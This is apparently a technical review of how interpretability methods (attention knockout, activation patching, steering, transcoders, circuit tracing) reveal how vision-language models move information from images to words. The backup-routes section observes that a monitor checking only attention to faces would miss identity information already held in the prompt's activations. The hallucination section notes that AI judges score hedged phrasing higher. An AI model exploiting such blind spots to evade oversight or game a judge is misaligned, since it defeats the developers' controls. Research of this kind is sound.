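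In LLaVA 1.5, codes for how high or low an object is in the picture also changed answers about whether it was in front of or behind another object, which suggests that they represent position on the flat picture rather than in three-dimensional space. Kang and colleagues found similar codes for time in video models, but a code for when something appears doesn't show that the model follows an individual object from one moment to the next.

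Cui and colleagues tried to correct errors on photographs by strengthening the position signal. They took the directions that their probes had learned for left, right, above and below, and added them to every visual token:

new token = token + α × direction

where α sets the strength. The test had 440 questions about COCO photographs, such as whether a dog was to the left or right of a newspaper. A model had to answer correctly with the two options in either order, so guessing would score 25%. The edit corrected 54.5% of the errors in Qwen2-VL-2B and 40.2% in Gemma 3 4B, while random directions corrected 13.1% and 9.6%.

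These are upper limits, because the researchers picked the best α for each question after checking which values gave the correct answer. They also reran every question with α fixed at 6, which shows how many correct answers the edit changes to wrong ones.

| Accuracy on all 440 questions | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60.0% | 52.7% |
| Best α for each question | 82% | 72% |
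| α of 6 for every question | 70.9% | 53.6% |
| No edit, with written reasoning | 75.2% | 46.4% |

With one fixed strength α, Gemma gained only about one point, and Qwen2-VL-2B gained less than it did from written reasoning. When the researchers chose α on some errors and tested it on others, the repair corrected 32% to 38% of the test errors in Qwen2-VL-2B and 22% to 29% in Gemma, although each test included only 21 to 41 errors. Newer and larger models need the repair much less, and Qwen3-VL-8B answered 98.6% of the questions correctly without it.

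It is also unclear why the edit works. As written, the formula makes the same addition to every token, so it doesn't directly increase the difference between left and right. Directions learned only from left and right also corrected 33% of the errors about above and below, compared with 35% for directions learned from above and below. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a shared code for "first" and "second", which would support an index. It could also mean that the edit makes the models give more weight to position in general. The experiment shows that these directions affect answers about photographs, but not that each object in a photograph has its own code.

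### What pointing changes

A model can also avoid interference by processing objects one at a time. Molmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from examples to write each object's coordinates as it counts. That training doesn't directly control the model's attention, so Molmo could write the coordinates without attending to one object at a time.

Haputhanthri and colleagues found that Molmo-7B's attention moved from object to object as it wrote their coordinates. For each pair of coordinates, the centre of its attention lay close to the place it was writing about, most closely in layer 19. When the researchers used patching to replace the attention for one object with the attention for another, the second object's coordinates became more likely, which confirmed that the attention affected the coordinates it wrote. This effect also peaked in layer 19, where they traced it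 to a small set of heads that they call search heads.

The model also seems to keep a record of what it has counted, separate from the object it is currently attending to. When the researchers gave it the attention for an object later in its usual order, it continued from there and skipped the objects in between. But when they gave it the attention for an earlier object, it didn't recount everything from that object onwards.

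Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to point reduced its attention to letters that shared a feature with the target and increased its attention to the target. One version was trained to point before answering and another to answer directly, both on pictures with a single target. Both were nearly perfect on such pictures. On pictures with up to 50 targets, where finding one should be easier, only the version that pointed remained accurate. This suggests that the other had learned the statistics of the training pictures instead of how to search.

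On counting tasks, models did worse when they wrote dots in place of the coordinates or described each object before giving its coordinates, so writing more text was not enough to get the full benefit. Writing the location first probably helps the model attend to an object before naming its features.

Written coordinates come closer to passing the four tests than anything these experiments found in the activations. The coordinates differ for two identical mugs, are easy to find in the text, and stay the same if a mug is painted another colour. Changing the model's attention also changes which coordinates it writes. But coordinates identify a place, so a moving mug in a video would need new ones in every frame and some way to show that they belong to the same mug.

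## Interventions that trace the route from image or video to words

Swapping position codes shows what a model uses to fetch an object's colour. Researchers have also traced the longer route a picture's content takes to the position where the model writes its next word, mostly by cutting connections between positions and checking whether the model can still answer.

### Cutting attention links

Attention knockout uses the mask in the attention formula to block chosen pairs of positions. To stop position t from reading position s, researchers set

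M(t, s) = −∞

When s is blocked, t's attention weights on the remaining positions grow so that they still sum to one. For example, if t gave 79% of its attention to s and about 11% to each of two other positions, blocking s would raise those two to 50% each. Some of the damage from a knockout may therefore come from amplifying the other positions as well as from removing s.

A common measure of the damage is the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer:

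change = 100 × (p₂ − p₁) / p₁

Here p₁ is the probability before the knockout and p₂ is the probability after it. If the probability of "red" falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the change is −25%. Researchers usually block several neighbouring layers together. In *Map the Flow*, Kim and colleagues blocked nine layers at a time because information could get around a narrower block.

Inspecting attention weights is less reliable than intervening on the model. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removed image tokens in LLaVA models and found that many tokens with high attention weights had little effect on the answer. Even within the main object, only a few tokens mattered.

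### What the prompt absorbs from a picture

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) applied knockouts to full descriptions. They gave InternVL2-76B, an open-weight model with 76 billion parameters, 80 COCO photographs and the request "describe the image". Over 60% of the attention from the generated words went to the prompt tokens, which made up less than 5% of all tokens. This generic request contains no information about the photograph, but it comes after the image in the input sequence, so its activations can absorb visual information before the model writes anything.

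To test this, the researchers blocked the direct route from the visual tokens to the generated words, so visual information could reach the words only through the prompt. The model still described the main objects, but it left out some details and added false ones. It described a person in a US Marine uniform and white cap as wearing a dark outfit and black cap, and it omitted the smartphone and water bottle. When the researchers instead blocked the route from the picture to the prompt, the model generated an apology for being unable to see images or repeated "I'm sorry" over and over.

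A language model scored each altered description by comparing its objects with those in the original description. It combined precision P and recall R as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If an altered description keeps three of nine objects and adds three new ones, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.33 and F1 is 0.4. The average F1 was also 0.4 when the generated words could receive information only from the prompt. It was 0 when the prompt couldn't receive information from the picture. Even a nearly unchanged description scored only about 0.8, because the judge sometimes matched objects inconsistently.

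The score of 0 does not prove that all visual information has to pass through the prompt. Although the generated words could still draw on the picture directly, the model computes its first word at the end of the prompt, so it probably began as if no picture were attached, and "I'm sorry" then made further apology likely. The score of 0.4 is better evidence, because the model could only have got those objects from visual information already in the prompt.

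Kaduri and colleagues also saved the activations from the prompt "describe the image" and reused them to answer yes-or-no questions about the same picture. With the prompt's activations alone, accuracy was 47% to 57% on the presence, number, position and colour of objects, where guessing would give 50%. It was 65% to 74% on recognizing posters, celebrities, artworks, scenes and landmarks. The prompt's activations thus contained the general subject of the picture but little about individual objects. Adding the 5% of visual tokens that received the most attention raised average accuracy over ten kinds of question from 61.0% to 81.5%, close to the 84.8% with the full input.

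Most of this transfer happened in the middle layers. When the researchers allowed access to the visual tokens only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of all layers, the descriptions scored between 0.75 and 0.81. In the second half of that range, attention from an object's name peaked on or right next to the object in 73% of cases.

### Two stages of transfer in question answering

*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) traces shorter answers in four LLaVA models. It uses questions such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" and keeps only those the model answered correctly.

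In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, blocking attention from the final position to the image made little difference for most question types. Blocking attention from the final position to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30%. Blocking attention from the question to the image had the largest effect, at two depths. In roughly the first five layers, it lowered the probability by an average of 60%. Around layer 10, it lowered the probability by about 21% for four of the six question types and by less for the other two.

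Zhang and colleagues then separated the visual tokens of the objects named in the question from all the others. Blocking the other tokens caused most of the early drop, and blocking the named objects' tokens caused most of the later one. They conclude that the model first adds general features of the whole picture to its representation of the question, then adds details of the relevant objects. After that, the combined information moves to the final position. Using a logit lens, they found the answer there in lowercase by the middle layers, and later layers mostly capitalized its first letter.

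The evidence is stronger for where the information comes from than for what it contains. A knockout shows which tokens pass information to the question, but not whether that information consists of "general features". The named objects also usually cover only part of a picture, so blocking everything else cuts more links than blocking the objects does, which may explain some of the larger early drop.

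### A single position that carries the picture

Some models depend on one position between the picture and the text. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary assembled models with two native multimodal ones, Meta's Chameleon and Emu3 from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The paper uses "native" only for models that were trained from scratch on images and text and can generate both, which is narrower than most companies' usage. In all the models studied, an end-of-image marker separates the picture from the text that follows.

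The researchers blocked the text from reading either this marker or the picture's own tokens. In the table, caption scores are CIDEr without the usual multiplication by 100, and question scores are accuracy.

| Model | What the text could not read | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | VQAv2 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | nothing blocked | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Chameleon-7B | end-of-image marker | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
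| Chameleon-7B | picture's tokens | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Emu3 | nothing blocked | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Emu3 | end-of-image marker | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Emu3 | picture's tokens | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | nothing blocked | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | end-of-image marker | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | picture's tokens | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

With the marker blocked, Chameleon could hardly caption at all, although text tokens could still attend to every visual token. With the visual tokens blocked instead, it kept more than half of its COCO score. LLaVA-OneVision showed the opposite pattern. Emu3 is a less clear case than Serra and colleagues suggest. On VQAv2, blocking the marker hurt Emu3 less than blocking the visual tokens did, although they write that it did more damage in both native models.

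Patching confirmed that the marker carries content. When the researchers replaced its activation with one from a picture of a different animal, Chameleon favoured the new animal in about 90% of cases and Emu3 in about 75%. The same replacement had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

A single position that carries a whole scene has to hold the features of every object at once, which makes it harder to bind each feature to the right object. Serra and colleagues tested the marker only for the kind of animal and for similarity between captions, so we don't know how well it keeps two objects' features apart.

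The researchers suggest that the gate results from training to generate images as well as text, training from scratch, and converting the picture into a fixed set of low-level image codes. Chameleon and Emu3 share all three properties, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Further training can weaken the gate. When the researchers fine-tuned a model with the marker blocked, it learned to pass visual information through other tokens, and blocking the marker afterwards did much less harm. They did not test native models that receive the picture as continuous vectors, as Gemma 4 12B does, so a model that a company calls "native" doesn't necessarily have a gate.

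### How frames exchange information

A video model has to compare frames before it can describe a change. Kim and colleagues tested where this happens by blocking attention from each frame to earlier frames in the first 16 layers of their video-trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly.

| Task | Fall in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| How the scene changes | 18.0 |
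| Which action came first | 20.2 |
| Which of two opposite actions occurred | 24.1 |
| Which way an object moves | 44.8 |
| How many objects are moving | 60.8 |

In free answers, the model sometimes reversed the event, describing a person standing up as sitting down and a sphere moving right as moving left. The tasks in the first three rows offer two options, so random guessing would have lowered accuracy by 50 points. The model therefore still had a good deal of useful information, perhaps from the question's access to all the frames. In most tasks, the same kind of block affected the version trained only on still images much less, so the model seems to have learned to rely on these links during video training.

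The researchers then kept only the attention links that their knockouts had identified as important. Frames could attend to one another in the early and middle layers, the question could attend to the video over a similar range, and the final position could attend to the question in the middle and late layers. This removed 58% of the links, but accuracy on the benchmark TVBench fell only from 51.5% to 51.2%. Removing the same number of links at random lowered it to 40.1%.

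Kim and colleagues used TVBench tasks to find the important layers, so other benchmarks are a fairer test. With only the reduced set of links, accuracy fell from 30.2% to 29.2% on TOMATO and from 46.1% to 45.5% on questions about long videos. Those links are therefore enough for much of what this model can do, although the full model may normally use the others too.

Information moved from the video through the question to the answer in much the same way whether the model chose the right or the wrong one of two opposite actions. The researchers attribute the errors to the earlier exchange of information between frames. An inspector would therefore not be able to tell from a map of the route whether the answer is right.

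Shi, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Matters*, studied how models determine the order of video frames. Qwen2.5-VL gives each visual token position numbers, including one for time, which attention uses when it compares tokens. To test whether the model gets the order from the time numbers, the researchers reversed them while leaving the frames in place. The correct answer's probability fell by only 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. When they instead reversed the frames but kept each frame's original time number, the probability fell by about 15 points on multiple-choice questions, even though the numbers still gave the correct order.

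Shi and colleagues conclude that the order comes mainly from the attention mask, which lets each frame attend to earlier frames but not later ones. The activations for a closed door can therefore encode that the door was open earlier, but those for the open door can't encode that it will close. This explanation applies only to models in which frames attend in one direction.

If each frame builds on earlier ones, the last frame should hold the most information about what changed. The researchers tested this by restricting the question's access to one of the model's four merged frames for a few layers at a time. Using only the last frame usually lowered probability by less than 2 points, while using only the first lowered it by more than 8 on multiple-choice questions. But restricting access to the last frame throughout layers 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points across five tests.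 The last frame gathers much of the information, but the earlier frames still contribute directly.

Another of their experiments bears on whether models follow individual objects. When each frame could read only the same or neighbouring places in earlier frames, the answer's probability fell by less than 1 point. It fell further when each frame could read the whole of the previous frame but nothing earlier. The model may therefore rely more on comparing the same place across frames than on following an object across the picture. The experiment can't settle this, because it restricted only a few layers at a time and didn't test whether the model could tell two identical objects apart.

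### Backup routes

Zhang and colleagues concluded that visual information reaches the answer through the question, while Neo and colleagues had used knockouts to argue that it goes directly from the image to the final position. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model can use either route and, more importantly, that blocking a route doesn't reveal whether the model normally uses it.

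To test which route a model uses, researchers replaced the activations of the question's words, in every layer, with those from a run with the same question but another picture and a different answer. If the answer changes to match the other picture, the model is reading the answer from the text. If it stays the same, the model is reading it from the visual tokens. The table compares this test with knockouts in Qwen3-VL-4B. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in points.

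| Task | Pictures | Answers that followed the text | Final position can't read the picture | Question can't read the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming an object | photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relating two objects | shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relating two objects | photographs | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Locating an object | shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
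| Locating an object | photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

When the model named an object, its answer almost always followed the visual tokens, yet blocking the final position from reading those tokens did not make its answers worse. The model was using this direct route but could switch to another, so a researcher who ran only the knockout would wrongly conclude that the direct route was unimportant.

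Salazar and colleagues confirmed that the activations of the question's words could supply the answer, even in a task where the model normally read it from the picture. They replaced the picture with random noise but gave the words their activations from a run with the real picture. The model then correctly named every shape and 81.9% of the objects in photographs.

The type of picture also affects the route. To locate an object, the model relied on the visual tokens when the picture contained a single shape, but on the text for photographs. The researchers suggest that in photographs the model may first have to find the right object among others. The model also relied more on the text to name an object when the question listed the possible answers. Rewording the question without changing the task or the form of the answer had no such effect. The main route for each task was the same in Qwen3-VL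 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion weights.

These differences explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies. Neo and colleagues studied object naming, which favours the direct route. Zhang and colleagues used six question types. Three listed the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?", and two compared objects or combined conditions. They saw a slight direct contribution from the picture only for the sixth, an open question about one object. Cui and colleagues asked for the colour of a square and found that the model took it from the picture, while Kang and colleagues asked about spatial relations and found position codes on the objects' words in the question.

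Neo and colleagues reported that accuracy fell when they stopped the final position from reading the picture, whereas Salazar and colleagues saw almost no loss when models named objects. The two studies used different models and pictures, so the backup route may work better in some cases than in others.

A knockout can also make a route look more important than it is. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, swapping the text's activations did not change the names the model gave to shapes, which suggests that the names came directly from the picture. But blocking the flow of information from the picture to the question reduced accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no picture, even though the direct route was still open. Perhaps the question's altered activations disrupted the model, as they probably did when InternVL2 generated an apology for not seeing an image.

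A diagram of how a model turns pictures into words is therefore unlikely to hold beyond the tasks, prompts and pictures used to draw it. To show what a model normally does, researchers need patching as well as knockouts. Even with both, they compare only the routes they thought to test. For example, Salazar and colleagues did not block the special tokens in the prompt, and suggest that visual information may have passed through them.

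Backup routes also make a model harder to control. Suppose a developer tries to stop a model from identifying people by blocking attention from its answer to the faces in a photograph. The prompt's activations may already contain information about who the person is. In the test by Kaduri and colleagues, the activations of the prompt "describe the image" were enough to answer 70% of yes-or-no questions about celebrities. A monitor that checked only the answer's attention to the face would miss this route.

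### From one-word answers to captions

Most of these experiments measured a single token (a word or part of a word). Zhang and colleagues used answers of a word or short phrase, and Shi and colleagues turned a captioning task into multiple choice so they could measure one token. Salazar and colleagues also supplied the beginning of a sentence, such as "The dog is located at the", and measured the next word. The preferred routes stayed the same, but the model didn't write the sentence itself.

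Kaduri and colleagues and Serra and colleagues tested freely written captions. Their knockouts show how much of a caption survives when a route is closed, but they didn't test which route supplied each word. *From Vision to Language* instead used 4,800 pairs of ready-made Italian captions, one true and one slightly altered, and measured the probability that two video models assigned to each caption. The models took in visual information mainly while processing the two captions, especially their nouns. Verbs mattered more when the captions described the order of events. However, the routes found for those captions come from a test on which the models did worse than guessing, giving the true caption the higher probability only 43% to 44% of the time. They chose correctly 73% to 77% of the time when asked to answer A or B.

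When a model writes a free-form answer, the route changes as the text grows. Kim and colleagues traced how information reached the verbs in answers about videos, such as "A boy swings a bat and runs to the bases". Visual information reached the first verb mostly through the question. For later verbs, the answer's earlier words contributed more, while the direct contributions of the video and the question shrank. So when the model writes "runs", some of its information about the video comes through words it has already written, including "swings".

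Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, examined when a model no longer needs the image. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects of a given colour. When the model answered with just the number, blocking the image after it had processed the question did not reduce accuracy. When it reasoned in writing first, the same block reduced accuracy. The drop was about two thirds as large if the block began after 32 tokens of the response, and small if it began after 64.

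The loss depended on the text's content as well as its length. When the researchers supplied a description that listed every object with its colour, the model no longer needed the picture, but it still needed it when the description left out the colours. They also replaced the picture's stored activations with those from another picture while the model was answering. Replacing them before the model had written the colours it needed shifted its answers towards the count in the other picture, while replacing them afterwards had less effect.

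Once a model has described an object, later statements about it may therefore rely more on that description than on the picture. If the description is wrong, the error could carry over to the rest of the caption, though Osaka and colleagues did not test this. They found that two runs with the same opening text could differ in how much they still needed the picture, depending on whether the model had been able to read the picture while processing the question. Someone reading the caption could not see this difference.

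## What circuit tracing explains and what it leaves out

Knockouts and patching test only the routes that researchers think of in advance. Circuit tracing instead starts from a word the model is about to write and works backward to the picture. It identifies the internal components that raised or lowered that word's score, then whatever influenced those components, and so on. This produces a graph that a person can try to read.

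### From neurons to features

After attention, each layer of the language model passes every position through a small network called an MLP. In Gemma 3 4B, this network has 10,240 neurons, each of which produces one number. Neurons make poor components for a graph because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), which introduced the current form of the method at Anthropic, attributes these mixed responses partly to superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

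Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three concepts. It could represent a dog as (1, 0), a sofa as (0, 1) and snow as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to both dogs and snow. This works when few concepts occur together, but a dog on a sofa gives (1, 1), which could also be a strong response to snow.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a small network, trained separately, that rewrites an activation h as a combination of a few directions chosen from a very large set:

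z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (h − b)))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and W_dec holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the top-k rule keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the strengths 3.1, 0.2, 1.7 and 0.9 become 3.1, 0, 1.7 and 0. Training minimizes the difference between ĥ and h. Because only a few features can be active at once, each has to account for something that recurs in the data. Researchers guess what that is from the pictures or text that activate the feature most.

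A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how a layer produced it. A transcoder instead takes the MLP's input x and learns to predict its output:

z(x) = TopK(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc))

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x)

The error term e(x) is the part of the output that the transcoder missed. It appears in the graph as a separate component, but nobody can say what it represents.

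The graph connects an earlier component s to a later feature t with the attribution

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t), where w(s→t) = d_sᵀ J r_t

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_s is the direction that s writes, and r_t is the direction that t reads. The matrix J describes how the layers in between carry a change from s to t. The attributions add up to the total input of t. Suppose a "planet" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to a "Mars" feature, so it contributes 1.2. If other features contribute 0.5 and the error terms contribute −0.3, the Mars feature's total input is 1.4. The sum is exact only because researchers freeze the attention weights and a scaling step called normalization at their values for that input.

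### Four pictures traced through Gemma 3 4B

Yang and colleagues applied this method to a vision-language model. They trained one transcoder for each of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers, using 144,000 passages of text, 144,000 ImageNet photographs with captions, and 72,000 pictures with questions and answers. Each transcoder had 163,840 features (64 for each dimension of the model's vectors), of which 48 could be active at any one token.

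Even so, a single picture produces a very large number of active entries:

48 features × 34 layers × 256 image tokens = 417,792

The prompt adds more features. After pruning, a graph usually contained fewer than 2,000 features, less than 0.5% of the original number. Human experts then grouped features with similar functions into nodes and added up the attributions between the groups. Computing one graph took 20 minutes on an H100 data-center processor. Finding the pictures and text that activate about 1,000 features took another 20 hours of processor time.

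Each graph explains one word-piece. For a photograph of a sea otter, the researchers needed two graphs, because the model writes "sea" and "otter" separately. These graphs contained a feature for sea lions, one for animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins, and one for the Pacific coastline where sea otters live. A caption of 30 word-pieces would take ten hours of computing for the graphs alone.

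The picture in the arithmetic example showed an unfinished sum, 1 + 2. Early layers had features for numerals, and later layers had visual features for the answer, 3. One of these visual features responded to charts, roughly where the axis reads 3, and others responded to groups of three objects. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model does part of the sum in visual form, but acknowledge that they can't easily distinguish features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result.

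The model could use the features for groups of three to get a number without encoding each object separately. The graph shows that these features exist, but not that the model generally counts this way.

When given a picture of a hand with six fingers and asked to complete "The number of fingers in the image is", the model answered 5, and 6 scored no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. The graph showed a direct path from the image to the word "5" through a visual feature for a hand together with the number five, so the model seems to have answered from what hands usually look like. Yang and colleagues found no feature for six and suggest that either the vision encoder represented the sixth finger too weakly or the language model ignored it. These explanations can't be distinguished from the graph, but they could be with a probe trained on the encoder's output for many images of hands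 with five and six fingers.

The graph for a picture of Mars went from a general planet feature to more specific ones, and finally to a feature that combined the planet's appearance with its name. Such combined features appeared only from about layer 20. The planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture showed neither. Finding a "space shuttle" feature in a graph therefore doesn't show that the model detected a shuttle in the picture or is about to mention one.

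### How closely the stand-in matches the model

Researchers measure a transcoder's error as the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the MLP's real output, ŷ is the transcoder's prediction and ȳ is the average output. A perfect transcoder scores 0, and one that always predicts the average scores 1. Yang and colleagues report that this error was lower in every layer when they trained transcoders on pictures and text than when they trained them on text alone, with the largest gap in the middle layers. But they tested each version on its own kind of data, so the comparison doesn't show how well a transcoder trained only on text would handle pictures.

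In a second study of the same model, *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues trained smaller transcoders with 40,960 features per layer. The average error was 0.049 with 64 features active and 0.054 with 256. It was higher, at 0.078, in a version that discouraged activity with a penalty instead of the top-k rule.

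Some features are "dead", meaning they almost never activate. In the transcoders that Yang and colleagues trained, early layers such as layer 3 had a much higher share of dead features than middle layers such as layer 15. The researchers also couldn't reliably identify features for colours and simple patterns in the early layers, although they believe the information is there. This is a serious gap for captioning, because a graph that starts with "planet" leaves out how the model recognized the planet.

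Small errors in each layer also add up. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model with their best transcoder, the most probable next token stayed the same for only 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easier text would probably give a higher figure. Adding the error terms back makes the outputs match exactly for a given prompt, but it doesn't guarantee that the transcoder and the model reach the answer the same way.

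Steering can test this. To set a feature's activation to a chosen value v, researchers change the model's activation by

h ← h + (v − z) d

where z is the feature's present value and d is the direction it writes. For the picture of Mars, Yang and colleagues turned off the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and turned on features they had found in a graph for a picture of Earth. The later features and the answer changed to Earth. This shows that the features can control the answer, but the researchers judged their steering results by inspection and give no success rate. They also ran the experiments with the transcoders in place of the MLPs, so the original model might respond differently.

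Ameisen and colleagues tested how well circuit-tracing graphs match the behavior of a language model. They ranked pairs of features by how strongly one influenced the other in the graph, then by how much removing the earlier feature affected the later one in the model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse after many layers. A graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but each important step in it needs its own test.

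### What a graph leaves out

Pruning removes the components with the least influence on the chosen word. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55, a size that a person could study, reduced its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. This score measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for. Pruning may do more damage with pictures, because one object can cover dozens of visual tokens. If 40 tokens on a dog each contribute a little to the word "dog", many could fall below the cut-off even though they matter together.

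Freezing attention causes a bigger problem, because the graph then shows what information moved from one position to another but not why the model attended to the position it came from. When a prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and Claude 3.5 Haiku later completes "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that name because it had followed "Aunt" before. Ameisen and colleagues write that this makes their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

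Binding is probably one of those cases. In the patching experiments on Qwen2-VL-7B, the model found an object by matching position codes in the attention queries and keys, then retrieved its colour. A graph with frozen attention could show that the word "red" came from the tokens of the square on the left, but not how the model selected that square over the one on the right, which is the step that would be most informative about object codes.

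*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention in terms of pairs of features. Neither study of Gemma 3 4B used this extension. Applying it to a picture of two mugs would test binding better than another graph with frozen attention.

A graph also normally shows only active features. If a model invents a detail because a feature for "can't tell" failed to activate, the graph will omit that feature. It will also omit backup routes that would take over only if the main one were blocked. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing two similar inputs and examining features that are active in only one. For the six-fingered hand, this would mean tracing a similar picture in which the model counts the fingers correctly.

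Finally, a graph describes one input, and the model may use different features for a similar picture. The graph for one picture of a dog on a sofa therefore doesn't necessarily show how the model describes other dogs on sofas. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve.

### Grounded and invented answers

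Damianos and colleagues examined whether traced paths distinguish answers based on the picture from invented ones. They first used their transcoders to rank the parts of a photograph by how much they contributed to a word in its caption, then blanked out the top ten. In the examples they show, this lowered the word's probability more than blanking out the parts that sparse autoencoders chose. They report no average over the whole dataset, so it is unclear how large or consistent the advantage is.

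The control experiment paired photographs with questions that don't need a picture, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Blanking out the top-ranked parts of the photographs changed almost nothing. Blanking out any other part of an irrelevant photograph would have done the same, so this result is weak evidence about whether the ranking is accurate. The graphs are better evidence because they contained very few connections between the image and the answer.

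The researchers then traced 150 of Gemma's answers to questions from HaloQuest, a test of visual hallucination. GPT-5 had labelled 50 of the answers correct and 100 hallucinated. The table gives the averages for five measures of the traced paths.

| Measure | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the ends of a path, in tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of the features' contributions | 3.75 | 3.71 |
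| Share of the most active feature | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Number of nodes along a path | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| Number of layers a path spans | 32.30 | 32.34 |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant but small. Entropy measures how evenly activity is spread over the features. If the logarithms are natural, 3.75 corresponds to an even spread over about 42 features and 3.71 to about 41. The difference in distance could also come from answer length, since later words are further from the picture.

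A simple classifier that combined the five measures had an AUC of 0.68, meaning that it would rate a hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a correct one 68% of the time. Guessing should give 0.50, but the study's random classifier scored 0.55, which shows how noisy a test of this size is. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on correct and hallucinated answers, was only 60%. The shape of a graph therefore contains some information about hallucination, but far too little for a reliable warning. The test also classified whole answers, so it doesn't identify which word the model invented.

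Comparing the features themselves may work better. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the features into three groups: some could respond only to image tokens, some only to text, and some to both. They scored an answer by the overlap in the shared group:

grounding = |S_V ∩ S_T| / |S_T|

S_V is the set of shared features that the picture activates, and S_T is the set that the answer activates. The score is the fraction of the answer's shared features that the picture also activates, so if an answer activates 40 and the picture activates 30 of those, the score is 0.75. In three models with 7 to 13 billion weights, using this score to choose the better of two answers for further training reduced hallucinations more than using an AI judge. This may be partly because judges give higher scores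 for style. Adding phrases such as "appears to be" raised the scores from three judges by 0.17 to 0.20 points without changing what the answers claimed.

This approach uses features for oversight and doesn't require anyone to read a graph, but it can't check binding (which property belongs to which object) if each feature represents a single property. An answer that swapped the colours of a grey dog and a red sofa would activate the same features as the correct answer and receive the full score.

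### Whether features are readable and repeatable

A graph is clear only if its features are. Yang and colleagues describe theirs as approximately "monosemantic", meaning that each has a single meaning, but Damianos and colleagues found that about 12% of 40,960 features responded to more than 100 different word-pieces, and 45 responded to all 2,413 in the sample. Only 4 were active for just one word-piece, which is less worrying because a good dog feature should also respond to "puppy".

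Image features are not necessarily harder to interpret than text features. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) had people judge sparse autoencoder features and individual neurons in the open-weight model LLaVA-NeXT from the images and text that activated them. Both were highly interpretable, and the features were only slightly better than the neurons. The neurons represented images more clearly than work on language models would suggest, so splitting activations into features may help less for images than for text. In later layers, more features had the same meaning for text and images, which agrees with the combined features that appeared around layer 20 in Gemma.

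Automatic labeling gave less favorable results. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) examined the first 5,000 features of a sparse autoencoder for a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. They used a second vision-language model to suggest a meaning for each feature, and classified 2,291 features as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as both. The other 42% got no label. The text labels were about as accurate as those for language models.

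For visual features, the researchers tested whether each label matched its own images better than the other labels did. On one measure, their labels ranked first 45% of the time, compared with 15% for an earlier method. Some of that improvement may come from ranking each label against fewer others, since the earlier method produced 1,391 visual labels. On a coarser test with six categories, such as objects and colours, the average score rose only from 20.8 to 22.0. Visual labels still can't be relied on without checking, because more than half of the new ones failed to rank first for their own images.

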